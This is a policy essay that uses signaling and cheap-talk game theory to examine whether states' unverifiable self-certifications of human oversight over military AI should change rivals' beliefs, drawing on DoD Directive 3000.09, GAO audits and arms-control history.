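# Cheap Talk and Military AI Self-Certification: What Unverifiable Declarations Tell Rivals

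## What a military AI self-certification claims and how a rival could learn from it

A military AI self-certification is a state's own declaration, with no outside check, that its military AI meets a stated standard of oversight. A government might declare that a human being approves every lethal strike, or that its lawyers and engineers review each AI-enabled weapon before troops receive it. Armed forces already use AI to pick out objects in drone video, coordinate swarms and help commanders plan. A government that cannot see how closely a rival supervises these systems has to plan for the chance that the supervision is poor. Issuing a declaration is the easiest way for the rival to ease that worry, but a state with poor supervision can issue an identical declaration just as easily.

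Arms control usually handles this problem with verification, procedures that let other parties check whether a declaration is true. Military AI has no agreed verification procedures, so a government has to decide how much a claim it cannot check should change its beliefs. Signaling theory, the branch of game theory that studies how people with private information persuade people who lack it, offers a fairly exact way to frame that decision.

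### What a state would be certifying

A serious certificate would cover at least human approval of force, weapons review, testing and command responsibility. Human approval means that a person decides, or has a real chance to decide, whether a system uses force. Weapons review means that lawyers examine a new weapon against the law of war before the armed forces field it. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to do this for every new weapon, with or without AI. Testing means trials under combat-like conditions. Command responsibility means that a named officer answers for what the system does, so that nobody can blame the software.

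The United States has put most of this in writing in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal Pentagon order known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012, and the latest public text dates from January 25, 2023. It chiefly requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon may still build autonomous weapons, which the directive defines as those that can select and engage targets after activation with no further action by an operator. When the 2023 text came out, an official stressed that it bans no particular weapon system, Breaking Defense reported. A certificate of compliance with 3000.09 would therefore mean that a certain process had taken place, not that a human approves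 each strike.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development can start. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The general counsel coordinates the legal review. Testers must establish that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else breaks off or asks the operator for more input. Operators need an interface they can readily understand and a clear way to switch functions off. Whoever authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

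Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack, as long as they engage materiel. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or any system that is not itself a weapon. The last exclusion is large because a lot of military AI is software that finds targets for people or for other weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, raises the possibility of treating the whole software "kill chain" as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

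The 2023 text may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still treated the update as pending on July 24. The deadline passed on September 3, and no new text seems to have become public since.

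Some members of Congress are uneasy about the rewrite. In a letter of June 12, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what would offset any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A statute would be harder to change than a directive. Without one, the Pentagon can change what an American assurance of compliance with 3000.09 covers by revising the text.

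The nearest international counterpart is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States released in February 2023 and which governments endorse without taking on any legal obligation. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student research paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, lists the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea among the signatories, but not China or Russia. Endorsing states pledge to keep their military AI within international law, and to develop it with methods and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", which means each state audits itself. The Pentagon directive has a very similar clause about technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, and neither document gives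 foreign governments anything to inspect.

A self-certification is a statement to the outside world that a state already follows certain rules, such as "our systems comply with 3000.09" or "we follow the Political Declaration". The directive and the declaration themselves both fall a little short of this, because the directive is an order to subordinates and the declaration is a promise about conduct.

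No states are publicly known to have a formal scheme for certifying their military AI to one another. In February 2023, NATO's review board for data and AI set out to write a certification standard for responsible AI, but it was meant to help allies and their suppliers check their own projects. The same year, Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme called "jurisdictional certification", in which a new international organization would judge whether a country's regulation of AI meets agreed standards. Participating countries would refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. The proposal covers only civilian AI, and no government appears to have put forward a military version.

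The proposal would not transfer easily to military AI. It relies on trade for leverage, and states do not sell their targeting software to their rivals. It also depends on certification by an outside body, which a self-certifying state declines to allow. And a military scheme would need a common standard, but diplomats do not yet share a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

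### Why an outsider cannot check the claim

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the American-Soviet agreement of 1987, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical to inspectors from the outside. Experts told the two apart with a neutron detector, because their different warhead configurations gave off different signatures. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent to the physical measurements used in nuclear verification, which trained experts can validate independently. Interpretability research, which tries to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes, has not yet produced evidence that experts would universally accept.

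Better instruments would solve only part of this, because oversight consists of what people do. Suppose foreign inspectors could read every parameter of a rival's targeting model. They would learn something about what the model does with an image, but not whether the officer who approves its suggestions has two minutes or four seconds to do so, whether she has ever refused one, or whether anybody has held back a weapon because a test went badly.

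The American record suggests how far practice can lag behind a published rule. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of that plan in October 2026. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete as of April. The office in charge had filled three of its ten positions as of February, and the working council meant to coordinate the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

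GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents said no requirements for their project matched the department's Responsible AI tenets (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026), and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. The projects included weapons for target recognition (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

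These ten projects show that a government can have a rule, perhaps sincerely, and still not put it into practice. We can't infer how common such gaps are from ten selected projects, since the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. But the way the Pentagon divides the work makes them more likely. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a central office that writes the guidance and individual services and agencies that carry it out. An official who signed a certificate for the whole department would be vouching for hundreds of projects run by other people.

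Software can also change after the declaration. A missile that an inspector counted in March is the same missile in June, but a model may have been retrained twice by then. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change so much that it falls outside the original approval. But the department itself decides whether a change is large enough to require a new review, and a rival sees neither version.

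The standard can also change. In January 2026 the Pentagon's new AI strategy kept the term "Responsible AI" but changed part of its meaning. According to GAO's summary, the strategy specified that Responsible AI means using models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.

Finally, the records that could settle the matter are mostly secret, often for good reason, since a record of how a weapon fails in testing could help an enemy defeat it. The Pentagon would say little even about whether reviews existed when a trade publication pressed it for months, as the headline of DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) suggests. The White House memorandum of June 2026 provides for a classified annex and for standardized testing methods at "appropriate classification levels", so a foreign government may not even learn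 what the tests are. Outsiders know even less about China's autonomous weapons, especially about who supervises them. Grantland and colleagues quote an earlier Brookings report which held that nobody could assess with high confidence whether, when or how far China had fielded weapons with greater autonomy.

### How a rival could learn from the claim anyway

It does not follow that the rival learns nothing. Whether it does depends on who would make the claim and who would not.

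Signaling theory calls the certifying state the sender and the rival the receiver. The sender knows (or thinks it knows) whether it is a complying state, meaning one that has the oversight it certifies, but the receiver starts with only a prior belief, which is the probability it gave to compliance before it heard anything. In its memorandum, the White House accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". A government that believes this has a low prior and will not be easy to reassure.

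Cheap talk is a message that a sender loses nothing by sending, that binds no one and that cannot be checked. A bare self-certification is close to a pure case. A costly signal is an act or statement that reveals something about the sender because some kinds of sender would not accept the loss it involves. When all kinds of sender send the same message, they are pooling, and the receiver cannot learn from the message which kind sent it. When different kinds send different messages, they are separating, and the receiver can tell them apart. Most real cases fall between the two, and the receiver has to calculate how much the message reveals.

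Let *p* be the prior probability that the state complies. Let *r* be the rate at which complying states certify, and *q* the false-certification rate, meaning the probability that a non-complying state would certify anyway. Bayes' rule then gives

belief after certification = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

The numerator is the chance that the state complies and certifies. The denominator is the chance that it certifies at all, honestly or not.

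Suppose 100 states are in the sender's position. With *p* = 0.4, 40 of them comply and 60 do not. Suppose also that every complying state certifies, so *r* = 1. If every non-complying state certifies too, 40 of the 100 certificates are true, and the receiver's belief that a certifying state complies stays at 0.40. If 70 percent of non-complying states certify, there are 42 false certificates alongside the 40 true ones, and the belief rises to 0.49. If 20 percent certify, there are only 12 false ones, and the belief rises to 0.77.

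| *r* | *q* | True certificates | False certificates | Belief after a certificate | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | no state is silent |
| 1 | 0.7 | 40 | 42 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 40 | 12 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 24 | 54 | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The last row is unusual because a certificate counts against its issuer. Only 60 percent of complying states certify, while 90 percent of non-complying states do, so a certificate lowers the receiver's belief that the issuer complies from 0.40 to 0.31. The issuer would have done better to stay silent.

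This could happen in practice. A state with careful oversight may prefer to say nothing, because it does not want to reveal how its weapons work or invite demands for proof. A state with poor oversight has more suspicion to dispel, and if it loses nothing by making a declaration, it has no reason to stay silent. Whether real states behave this way is an empirical question. The Pentagon's reticence in 2023 shows only that a state can stay silent for reasons other than guilt.

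In odds form, the rule is that the odds of compliance after a certificate equal the prior odds multiplied by *r*/*q*. The strength of the evidence therefore depends only on the ratio of the two rates, not on how high either one is. A certificate issued by half of complying states and a tenth of non-complying states is stronger evidence of compliance than one issued by every complying state and half of non-complying states. Strong reassurance requires false certification to be rare. If all complying states certify, a certificate can raise a receiver's estimate of the probability of compliance from 0.4 to 0.9 only if about 7 percent or fewer of non-complying states also certify.

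The receiver's conclusion still depends heavily on its prior. With the fairly good certificate in the third row (*r* = 1, *q* = 0.2), a receiver who began with a 0.8 probability that the state is complying ends at 0.95. One who began at 0.1 ends at 0.36, and still thinks the state is probably not complying. Both have reasoned correctly, so the same certificate can convince an ally and leave a rival's defense planners unconvinced.

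Compliance is a matter of degree. The GAO findings describe a department that had finished only part of its own plan, so a receiver would have to set a threshold for compliance before the formula meant anything. A more awkward problem is that *q* includes honest mistakes as well as lies. It covers every non-complying state that certifies, including those whose leaders believe they comply because nobody has told them otherwise. Confidence in a rival's good faith therefore does not show that *q* is low.

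The receiver has to estimate *r* and *q* from the sender's incentives and record, because nobody can observe them directly. The main disagreements about self-certification are over those estimates.

Those who would discount such declarations entirely think that *q* is about as high as *r*, because a non-complying state gains from being believed and loses nothing by certifying. It therefore certifies as readily as a complying state, and the rival's belief stays at *p*.

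A more hopeful view is that *q* drops below *r* even without a penalty wherever the two sides' interests overlap. A state whose air defenses fire without human approval may want its rival to know this, so that the rival's pilots stay clear and nobody starts a war by accident. That state then has a reason not to certify human control it lacks.

Others expect punishment to deter false certificates. If a false certificate is likely to be exposed, and the leader or state that issued it would then face consequences at home or abroad, fewer non-complying states will risk issuing one and *q* falls. Fear of punishment might also push a careless government to check its own practice before certifying, which would reduce honest errors too.

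The remaining position is that a declaration is uninformative by itself, so the receiver should look at any sacrifice that accompanies it. *r* and *q* become the rates at which each kind of state both certifies and makes the sacrifice. Suppose 60 percent of complying states would do both, and 10 percent of the others. Then 24 of the hundred states certify truthfully and 6 certify falsely, and the receiver's belief that such a state complies rises from 0.40 to 0.80, even though many complying states drop out because they find the sacrifice too great.

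## The case for discounting unverifiable certifications entirely

Sceptics about self-certification think that *q* equals *r*, so a certification should not change what a rival believes. Their reasoning developed from research on why governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

Suppose two states have $100 to divide. Either can go to war over it, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all of it. War is then worth $30 to each side on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The political scientist James Fearon used this example in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to ask why governments ever miss such a bargain. Fearon thought the common answer, that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve and so the other miscalculates, was incomplete because governments can talk. German leaders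 in 1914 could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. He argued that talk doesn't solve the problem because a government with private information often has an incentive to misrepresent it.

In Fearon's model, state A decides how much of a disputed good to take, and state B then gives way or fights. A does not know how costly B would find a war. Before A moves, B may make any statement it likes at no cost. If A took less from states that sounded determined, every B would sound determined, including those that would never fight. A can work this out in advance, so it ignores the statement. A makes the same demand whatever B says, and war is as likely as if B had kept quiet. (Fearon proved this for cases where A does not choose at random among demands, and conjectured that it holds more widely.)

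On July 21, 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German state secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian warning was true, but it had little effect on German leaders because they knew a bluffing Russia would have said the same.

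### From looking strong to looking safe

Fearon's logic is about states that want to look strong, but it also applies to certifying states, which want to look safe, if every kind of state wants the same response from its rival. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) gives an example with a job applicant, Sally, whose ability only she knows. The company wants to put her in a demanding job if she is able and an easy one if she is not. Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job whether or not she can do it, and at most 1 from the easy one. She will therefore claim to be able in either case, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

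A state with poor oversight of its military AI is in much the same position. If its rival thinks the state supervises its weapons well, the rival may relax its forces a little, allies may share more data, and demands for inspections may become somewhat less urgent. A careless state wants these benefits as much as a careful one does, and perhaps more.

In the example of 100 hypothetical states, if all 40 complying states certify but only 12 of the other 60 do, each of the 48 silent states can raise the rival's estimate that it complies from zero to about 0.77 by issuing a press release. As more of them do so, the estimate for certifying states falls, reaching 0.49 once 42 non-complying states have certified. That is still well above zero, so the remaining states still have a reason to certify. The process stops only when all 60 have certified, and by then the rival's estimate is back to 0.40.

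Even if rivals share an interest in preventing accidents, that may not be enough to keep their declarations honest. Farrell and Rabin report an argument to this effect by the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. A hunter who goes after stag alone gets nothing, while the other gets 8. Both would like to end up hunting stag together. But a hunter who has privately decided on rabbits still prefers the other to hunt stag, because he then gets 8 instead of 7, so he too will promise to hunt stag. Similarly, a government that plans to loosen human control over its weapons would still like its rival to keep tight control. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal.

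### The babbling equilibrium

Game theorists call the sceptics' outcome a babbling equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no one can gain by changing only their own behavior. Here the receiver ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to make them depend on the truth, and because they don't, the receiver is right to ignore them. Even a clear declaration that military AI is under proper human control would be babbling if every government made it regardless of whether it was true.

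Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from 2024. Some games have no other kind, and the slides give the example of a sender who always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions. The sceptics' argument requires certification to be a game with only babbling equilibria. If it had other kinds too, the sceptics would have shown only that rivals might ignore certificates, which is a much weaker claim than that they should.

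### "Trust, but verify"

American officials have held a less formal version of this view for decades. When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987, Reagan quoted the Russian maxim "trust, but verify", and Gorbachev remarked that Reagan repeated it at every meeting. In *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, Reagan (1987) then described inspection teams from each country that would live on the other's territory, so the treaty depended little on trust.

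In a July 2020 speech excerpted in CSIS's *From Competition to Confrontation with China*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo changed "trust but verify" to "distrust and verify" for China. He wanted American policy to respond to Chinese leaders' behavior rather than their statements. Pompeo's version goes further than Fearon's logic. An uninformative certificate gives a rival no reason to trust the certifier less, so a rival that distrusts the certifier after hearing the certificate must have distrusted it already.

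Some supporters of an agreement also start from distrust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes an AI safety pact that would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust. The distrust seems mutual, since the full title of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem. Beijing presumably discounts American assurances for similar reasons.

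The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, published a harsher argument in July 2026. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the inputs to it, such as chips, factories, engineers and electricity. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change in any inventory that an inspector could see. The authors conclude that meaningful verification against an adversary is almost impossible and that Washington should instead deny China and other adversaries access to the inputs. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section with the category-error argument.)

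This argument is against treaties that limit AI, and a self-certification does not limit anything. A government could certify that an officer approves each strike without anyone counting its chips. But the argument's pessimism about verification still applies, because a state that certifies falsely has little to fear if nobody can catch it. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are less pessimistic, arguing in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could give the two countries more room to cooperate on AI risks that cross borders.

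The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, gave narrower advice in the week before the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Its *AI Dialogue with China* welcomed talks but urged the American side not to sign anything, citing two past treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleship tonnage. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the other parties had spent years designing their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons program. R Street considers the Soviet case worse because the parties that complied never saw the violation coming.

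This advice still allows a government to issue a declaration. R Street approves of voluntary norms and crisis channels, which do not oblige anyone to hold back while a rival presses on. By that standard, a government can safely issue a self-certification but takes a risk if it believes another government's. The newest pledge of this kind came in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

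### False reassurance

The worry about false reassurance is slightly at odds with the theory. In a babbling equilibrium, the receiver knows that the message carries no information, so it fools nobody. The worry makes sense if real governments are less careful than the receivers in the models, or if legislators looking for savings treat a rival's certificate as a reason to cut a precaution the military would have kept.

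It also gives the sceptics a fallback argument if *q* is lower than *r*. Suppose a government keeps its patrol aircraft well away from a rival's automated air defenses. By dropping this precaution, it would gain 1 unit if a human really does approve each shot and lose 9 units if not. It should therefore drop the precaution only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the rival complies. A certificate that raises its estimate from 0.40 to 0.77 is informative, but the aircraft should still stay away. Fearon allows for something similar in his appendix, where messages can shift A's beliefs without changing what A does.

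The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If a mistake meant a loss of only 2 units, the threshold would be about 67 percent and the same certificate would justify a change. So the fallback argument is persuasive for decisions where misplaced trust could be disastrous, but not for decisions that risk little or are easily reversed, such as agreeing to a meeting between technical staff.

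### Whether promises bind only open societies

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that people in the United States and allied countries would more or less obey any rules on AI, because the rule of law supports treaties there, while members of the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that Beijing favors arms control because it intends to cheat and because China, which is behind in some critical areas, gains from slowing everyone else down. They see the same pattern in Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and in Soviet nuclear arms control. R Street makes a milder version of the argument without saying which country would defect.

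This objection is serious for a binding treaty but weaker for a self-certification. No American court would enforce a press statement about human oversight, and the rule of law did not prevent the gaps the GAO found.

The charge also undercuts the case for discounting every certificate. If American law and politics stop the government from cheating, then *q* is low for the United States, and a Chinese analyst who accepted Dodge and Hochberg's argument ought to give American certificates some weight. The argument supports discounting certificates from closed states if those states face no consequences for breaking their word, but political scientists dispute that they face none.

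### Babbling is not the only possible outcome

Farrell and Rabin also describe a version of Sally's problem with slightly different payoffs. If her ability is low, the demanding job is worth 0 to her, because the stress would make her miserable, while the easy job is still worth 1. She therefore has no reason to lie, and the company can believe what she says about her ability without a diploma or test.

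Babbling is still an equilibrium in this version, since the company could treat everything she says as noise. Farrell and Rabin call that outcome "absurd". People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. If they find no motive for lying, they usually accept it.

Later work gives this intuition some mathematical support. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which players must use monotonic strategies, meaning roughly that higher types send higher messages and higher messages get higher responses. Under a standard condition, only one equilibrium survives when players repeatedly rule out strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Players who keep adjusting to each other's behavior also reach this equilibrium. The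 paper presents both results as reasons to expect informative equilibria.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still discount certificates. These arguments help to choose between equilibria when an informative one exists, but none exists if every sender wants the same response, as Sally does when she would take the demanding job regardless. The disagreement is therefore about what certifying states want, and the sceptics' assumption that they all want the same response is a strong one. Every government plausibly wants a reputation for responsible military AI, but it is less obvious that every government wants its rival to believe each specific claim about each weapon, whether or not the claim is true.

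### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a model to show why it is unsafe to infer that a state refusing inspections has something to hide, an inference sceptics are often tempted to make.

A state wants to know whether its rival is arming. The rival can stay closed, leaving the state to rely on spies and satellites, or it can open itself to monitoring. Monitoring raises the chance that the state detects a violation, but it may also reveal where the rival's bases are weak, how good its other weapons are, or whom to recruit as an agent, and so improve the state's prospects in a war.

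An agreement then has to meet two requirements. Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement is that monitoring must reveal enough that cheating would probably be caught. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the rival would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. Suppose the rival needs an 80 percent chance of detecting a violation, but any inspection with more than a 50 percent chance of detecting one would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. No level of monitoring meets both requirements, so the states make no agreement, even if the inspected state would have kept it.

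In the model, if inspections revealed only compliance, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave the rival no worse off than it would be without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. The obstacle to agreement is that inspections can also expose other secrets. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman add that a state without a deal stays closed to protect its position in a future conflict, not to conceal its arming, since in that version of the model everyone already knows it will arm.

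Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that the programs were continuing. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise them because Iraq was so good at concealment. The obstruction contributed to the 2003 war.

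Coe and Vaynman also read the interwar naval limits differently from R Street. They consider the limits the most successful arms control of the period, and say these succeeded because spies could verify the construction of large warships without inspections. Britain resisted inspections of its other forces for fear of revealing how weak they were.

Military AI looks like a hard case on both counts. Software is small, quick to change and often similar to civilian products, so inspectors would need a lot of access to verify a declaration. To check that an officer has a real chance to reject a target, they might need engagement logs, test results and time inside a command post. The same access would also reveal how fast the post can react and which targets its systems miss. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse in states that control the press and whose military runs the relevant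 facilities. China might therefore have stronger reasons than the United States to refuse inspectors, even if its oversight were equally good.

Better monitoring technology may help less than hoped. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the model to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs. The analytic tools that detect a prohibited run can also infer secrets from innocuous data. For example, a pattern of chip outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. A state that fears this will release less data, which will leave its rival with more doubt and lead it to demand more access. A stronger monitoring system can therefore make agreement harder. Daley wants monitoring channels that separate the proof of compliance from everything else, but considers it a matter of conjecture whether they can work against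 a hostile state.

If most compliant states would refuse inspectors too, a refusal is weak evidence of non-compliance. Suppose 40 of 100 states comply, and 36 of them refuse inspectors, as do all 60 non-compliant states. A rival who sees a refusal should lower its estimate of compliance only from 0.40 to 0.375. But the certificate is no more convincing, because the 36 compliant states that refuse and the 60 non-compliant ones can all issue the same one.

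## The case that costless statements inform when interests overlap

The sceptics' argument depends on every state wanting its rival to trust it as much as possible, but some states would want less trust than that. A government whose air-defense batteries fire without human approval may want its rival to think fairly well of its oversight, but not so well that the rival's pilots fly within range. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a sender can convey when it wants a somewhat different response from the one a fully informed receiver would choose.

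### Coarse claims and exact ones

Let θ be the quality of a state's oversight, from 0 (none) to 1 (the best possible). The state knows θ, while its rival thinks every value equally likely. The rival chooses a level of trust *a* and does best when *a* equals θ. The state does best when *a* equals θ + *b*, where the bias *b* is the amount of undeserved trust it would like. Each side's payoff falls with the square of the distance from its ideal:

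rival's payoff = −(*a* − θ)²

state's payoff = −(*a* − θ − *b*)²

Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the rival believed exact figures, a state at 0.25 would claim 0.35. The rival would learn to subtract 0.1, the state would add another 0.1, and the figures would soon be uninformative. Farrell and Rabin point out that this spiral assumes the rival will believe whatever figure the state claims. If the rival will believe only a few possible claims, the smallest available exaggeration may be larger than the state wants.

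Suppose states can say only "weak" or "adequate", with 0.3 as the dividing line. On hearing "weak", the rival sets its trust at 0.15, the middle of the lower range. On hearing "adequate", it sets its trust at 0.65, the middle of the upper range. No state gains by lying under this arrangement. A state at 0.25 wants trust of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "weak". A state at 0.35 wants 0.45, so it says "adequate". A state at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent between them.

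Only one position for the line between "weak" and "adequate" works. If the line is at *c*, the rival's response is *c*/2 to "weak" and (1 + *c*)/2 to "adequate". A state exactly on the line is indifferent between these responses only if its ideal response, *c* + *b*, is halfway between them. That gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*, or 0.3 when *b* is 0.1. When *b* reaches 0.25, *c* falls to zero, so no state is willing to say "weak" and the rival learns nothing from "adequate".

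The variance of θ measures how much the rival still doesn't know. It starts at 1/12, or 0.083, and averages 0.031 with two messages. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same figure for this case. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several values of *b*.

| Bias *b* | Distinct messages | Dividing points | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |
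| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |

A certificate can therefore be credible in its broad claims but not in its details. A rival might reasonably believe that a state's oversight of its autonomous weapons exceeds some low standard. Without verification, it should not believe that officers spend 40 seconds on each target and reject a tenth of them, even though detail usually makes a claim sound more trustworthy.

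Claims also have to get vaguer as they get more flattering. An equation in Wolitzky's (2024) *Lecture 4* implies that each band of states must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. At *b* = 0.1, "weak" covers the bottom 30 percent of the scale and "adequate" covers the other 70 percent. A rival that hears "adequate" still faces a variance of 0.041, about half the initial variance. It learns much more from an admission of weakness, but governments rarely publish those. Silence is a poor substitute because governments may stay silent for reasons other than weakness.

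Babbling remains an equilibrium here, but Wolitzky describes an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for setting it aside. If the rival ignored every statement, it would give every state a trust level of 0.5. With *b* at 0.1, a state with no oversight wants only 0.1, so it would rather confess and get 0 than 0.5. The rival has no obvious reason to doubt such a confession, and once it believes one, it is no longer ignoring what states say. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that the model's equilibria exist, but they also supplied a correct one.

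The limit of 0.25 applies to a single message that always arrives intact. Blume and colleagues show that if transmission sometimes fails, a sender can convey something at any bias below 0.5. They credit the idea to Roger Myerson, who imagined a carrier pigeon that reaches its destination only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this doubt can make honest communication possible when it would not be with a reliable messenger. But the gain can be small. At a bias of 0.1, an error rate of one in 126 cuts the remaining variance only from 0.031 to 0.030.

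The model's weakest assumption for military AI is probably that the rival knows *b*. An analyst in Beijing does not know whether Washington wants slightly more trust than it deserves or as much as it can get, and the two cases call for opposite readings of the same certificate. The model also assumes that the state knows its own θ, which the GAO's findings make doubtful for the Pentagon. Finally, the model assumes that the rival uses the truth only to set its trust at the right level, but a real rival might use an admission of weakness to plan an attack, and talk achieves nothing if the two sides' interests are exactly opposed.

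Even a state that always wants more trust may be able to make credible comparisons. Wolitzky describes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a customer will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it is. The customer learns nothing from hearing that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. When the customer listens to that advice, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides benefit. Similarly, a government might credibly say that it supervises its missile-warning software more closely than its drone swarms. The rival would learn which system to be more wary of, but not how well either is supervised. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria survive if the seller cares even slightly which good it sells, and a government surely cares which of its weapons its rival worries about.

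### Promises about conduct

A certificate describes present practice, but the rival mostly wants to know what the state will do next. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to statements about future conduct. A statement is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, wants to carry it out. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants to be believed only when the statement is true. If someone who wants to have dinner with a friend tells him "I'm off to Eatery 2", her statement passes both tests. She will want to go there if she thinks he is coming, and she would not want to send him there if she were going elsewhere.

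A promise can pass the first test but fail the second. The table replaces Aumann's two hunters with two states, each choosing between restraint and automation. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the state making the promise, and the second is the rival's payoff.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State shows restraint | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| State automates | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

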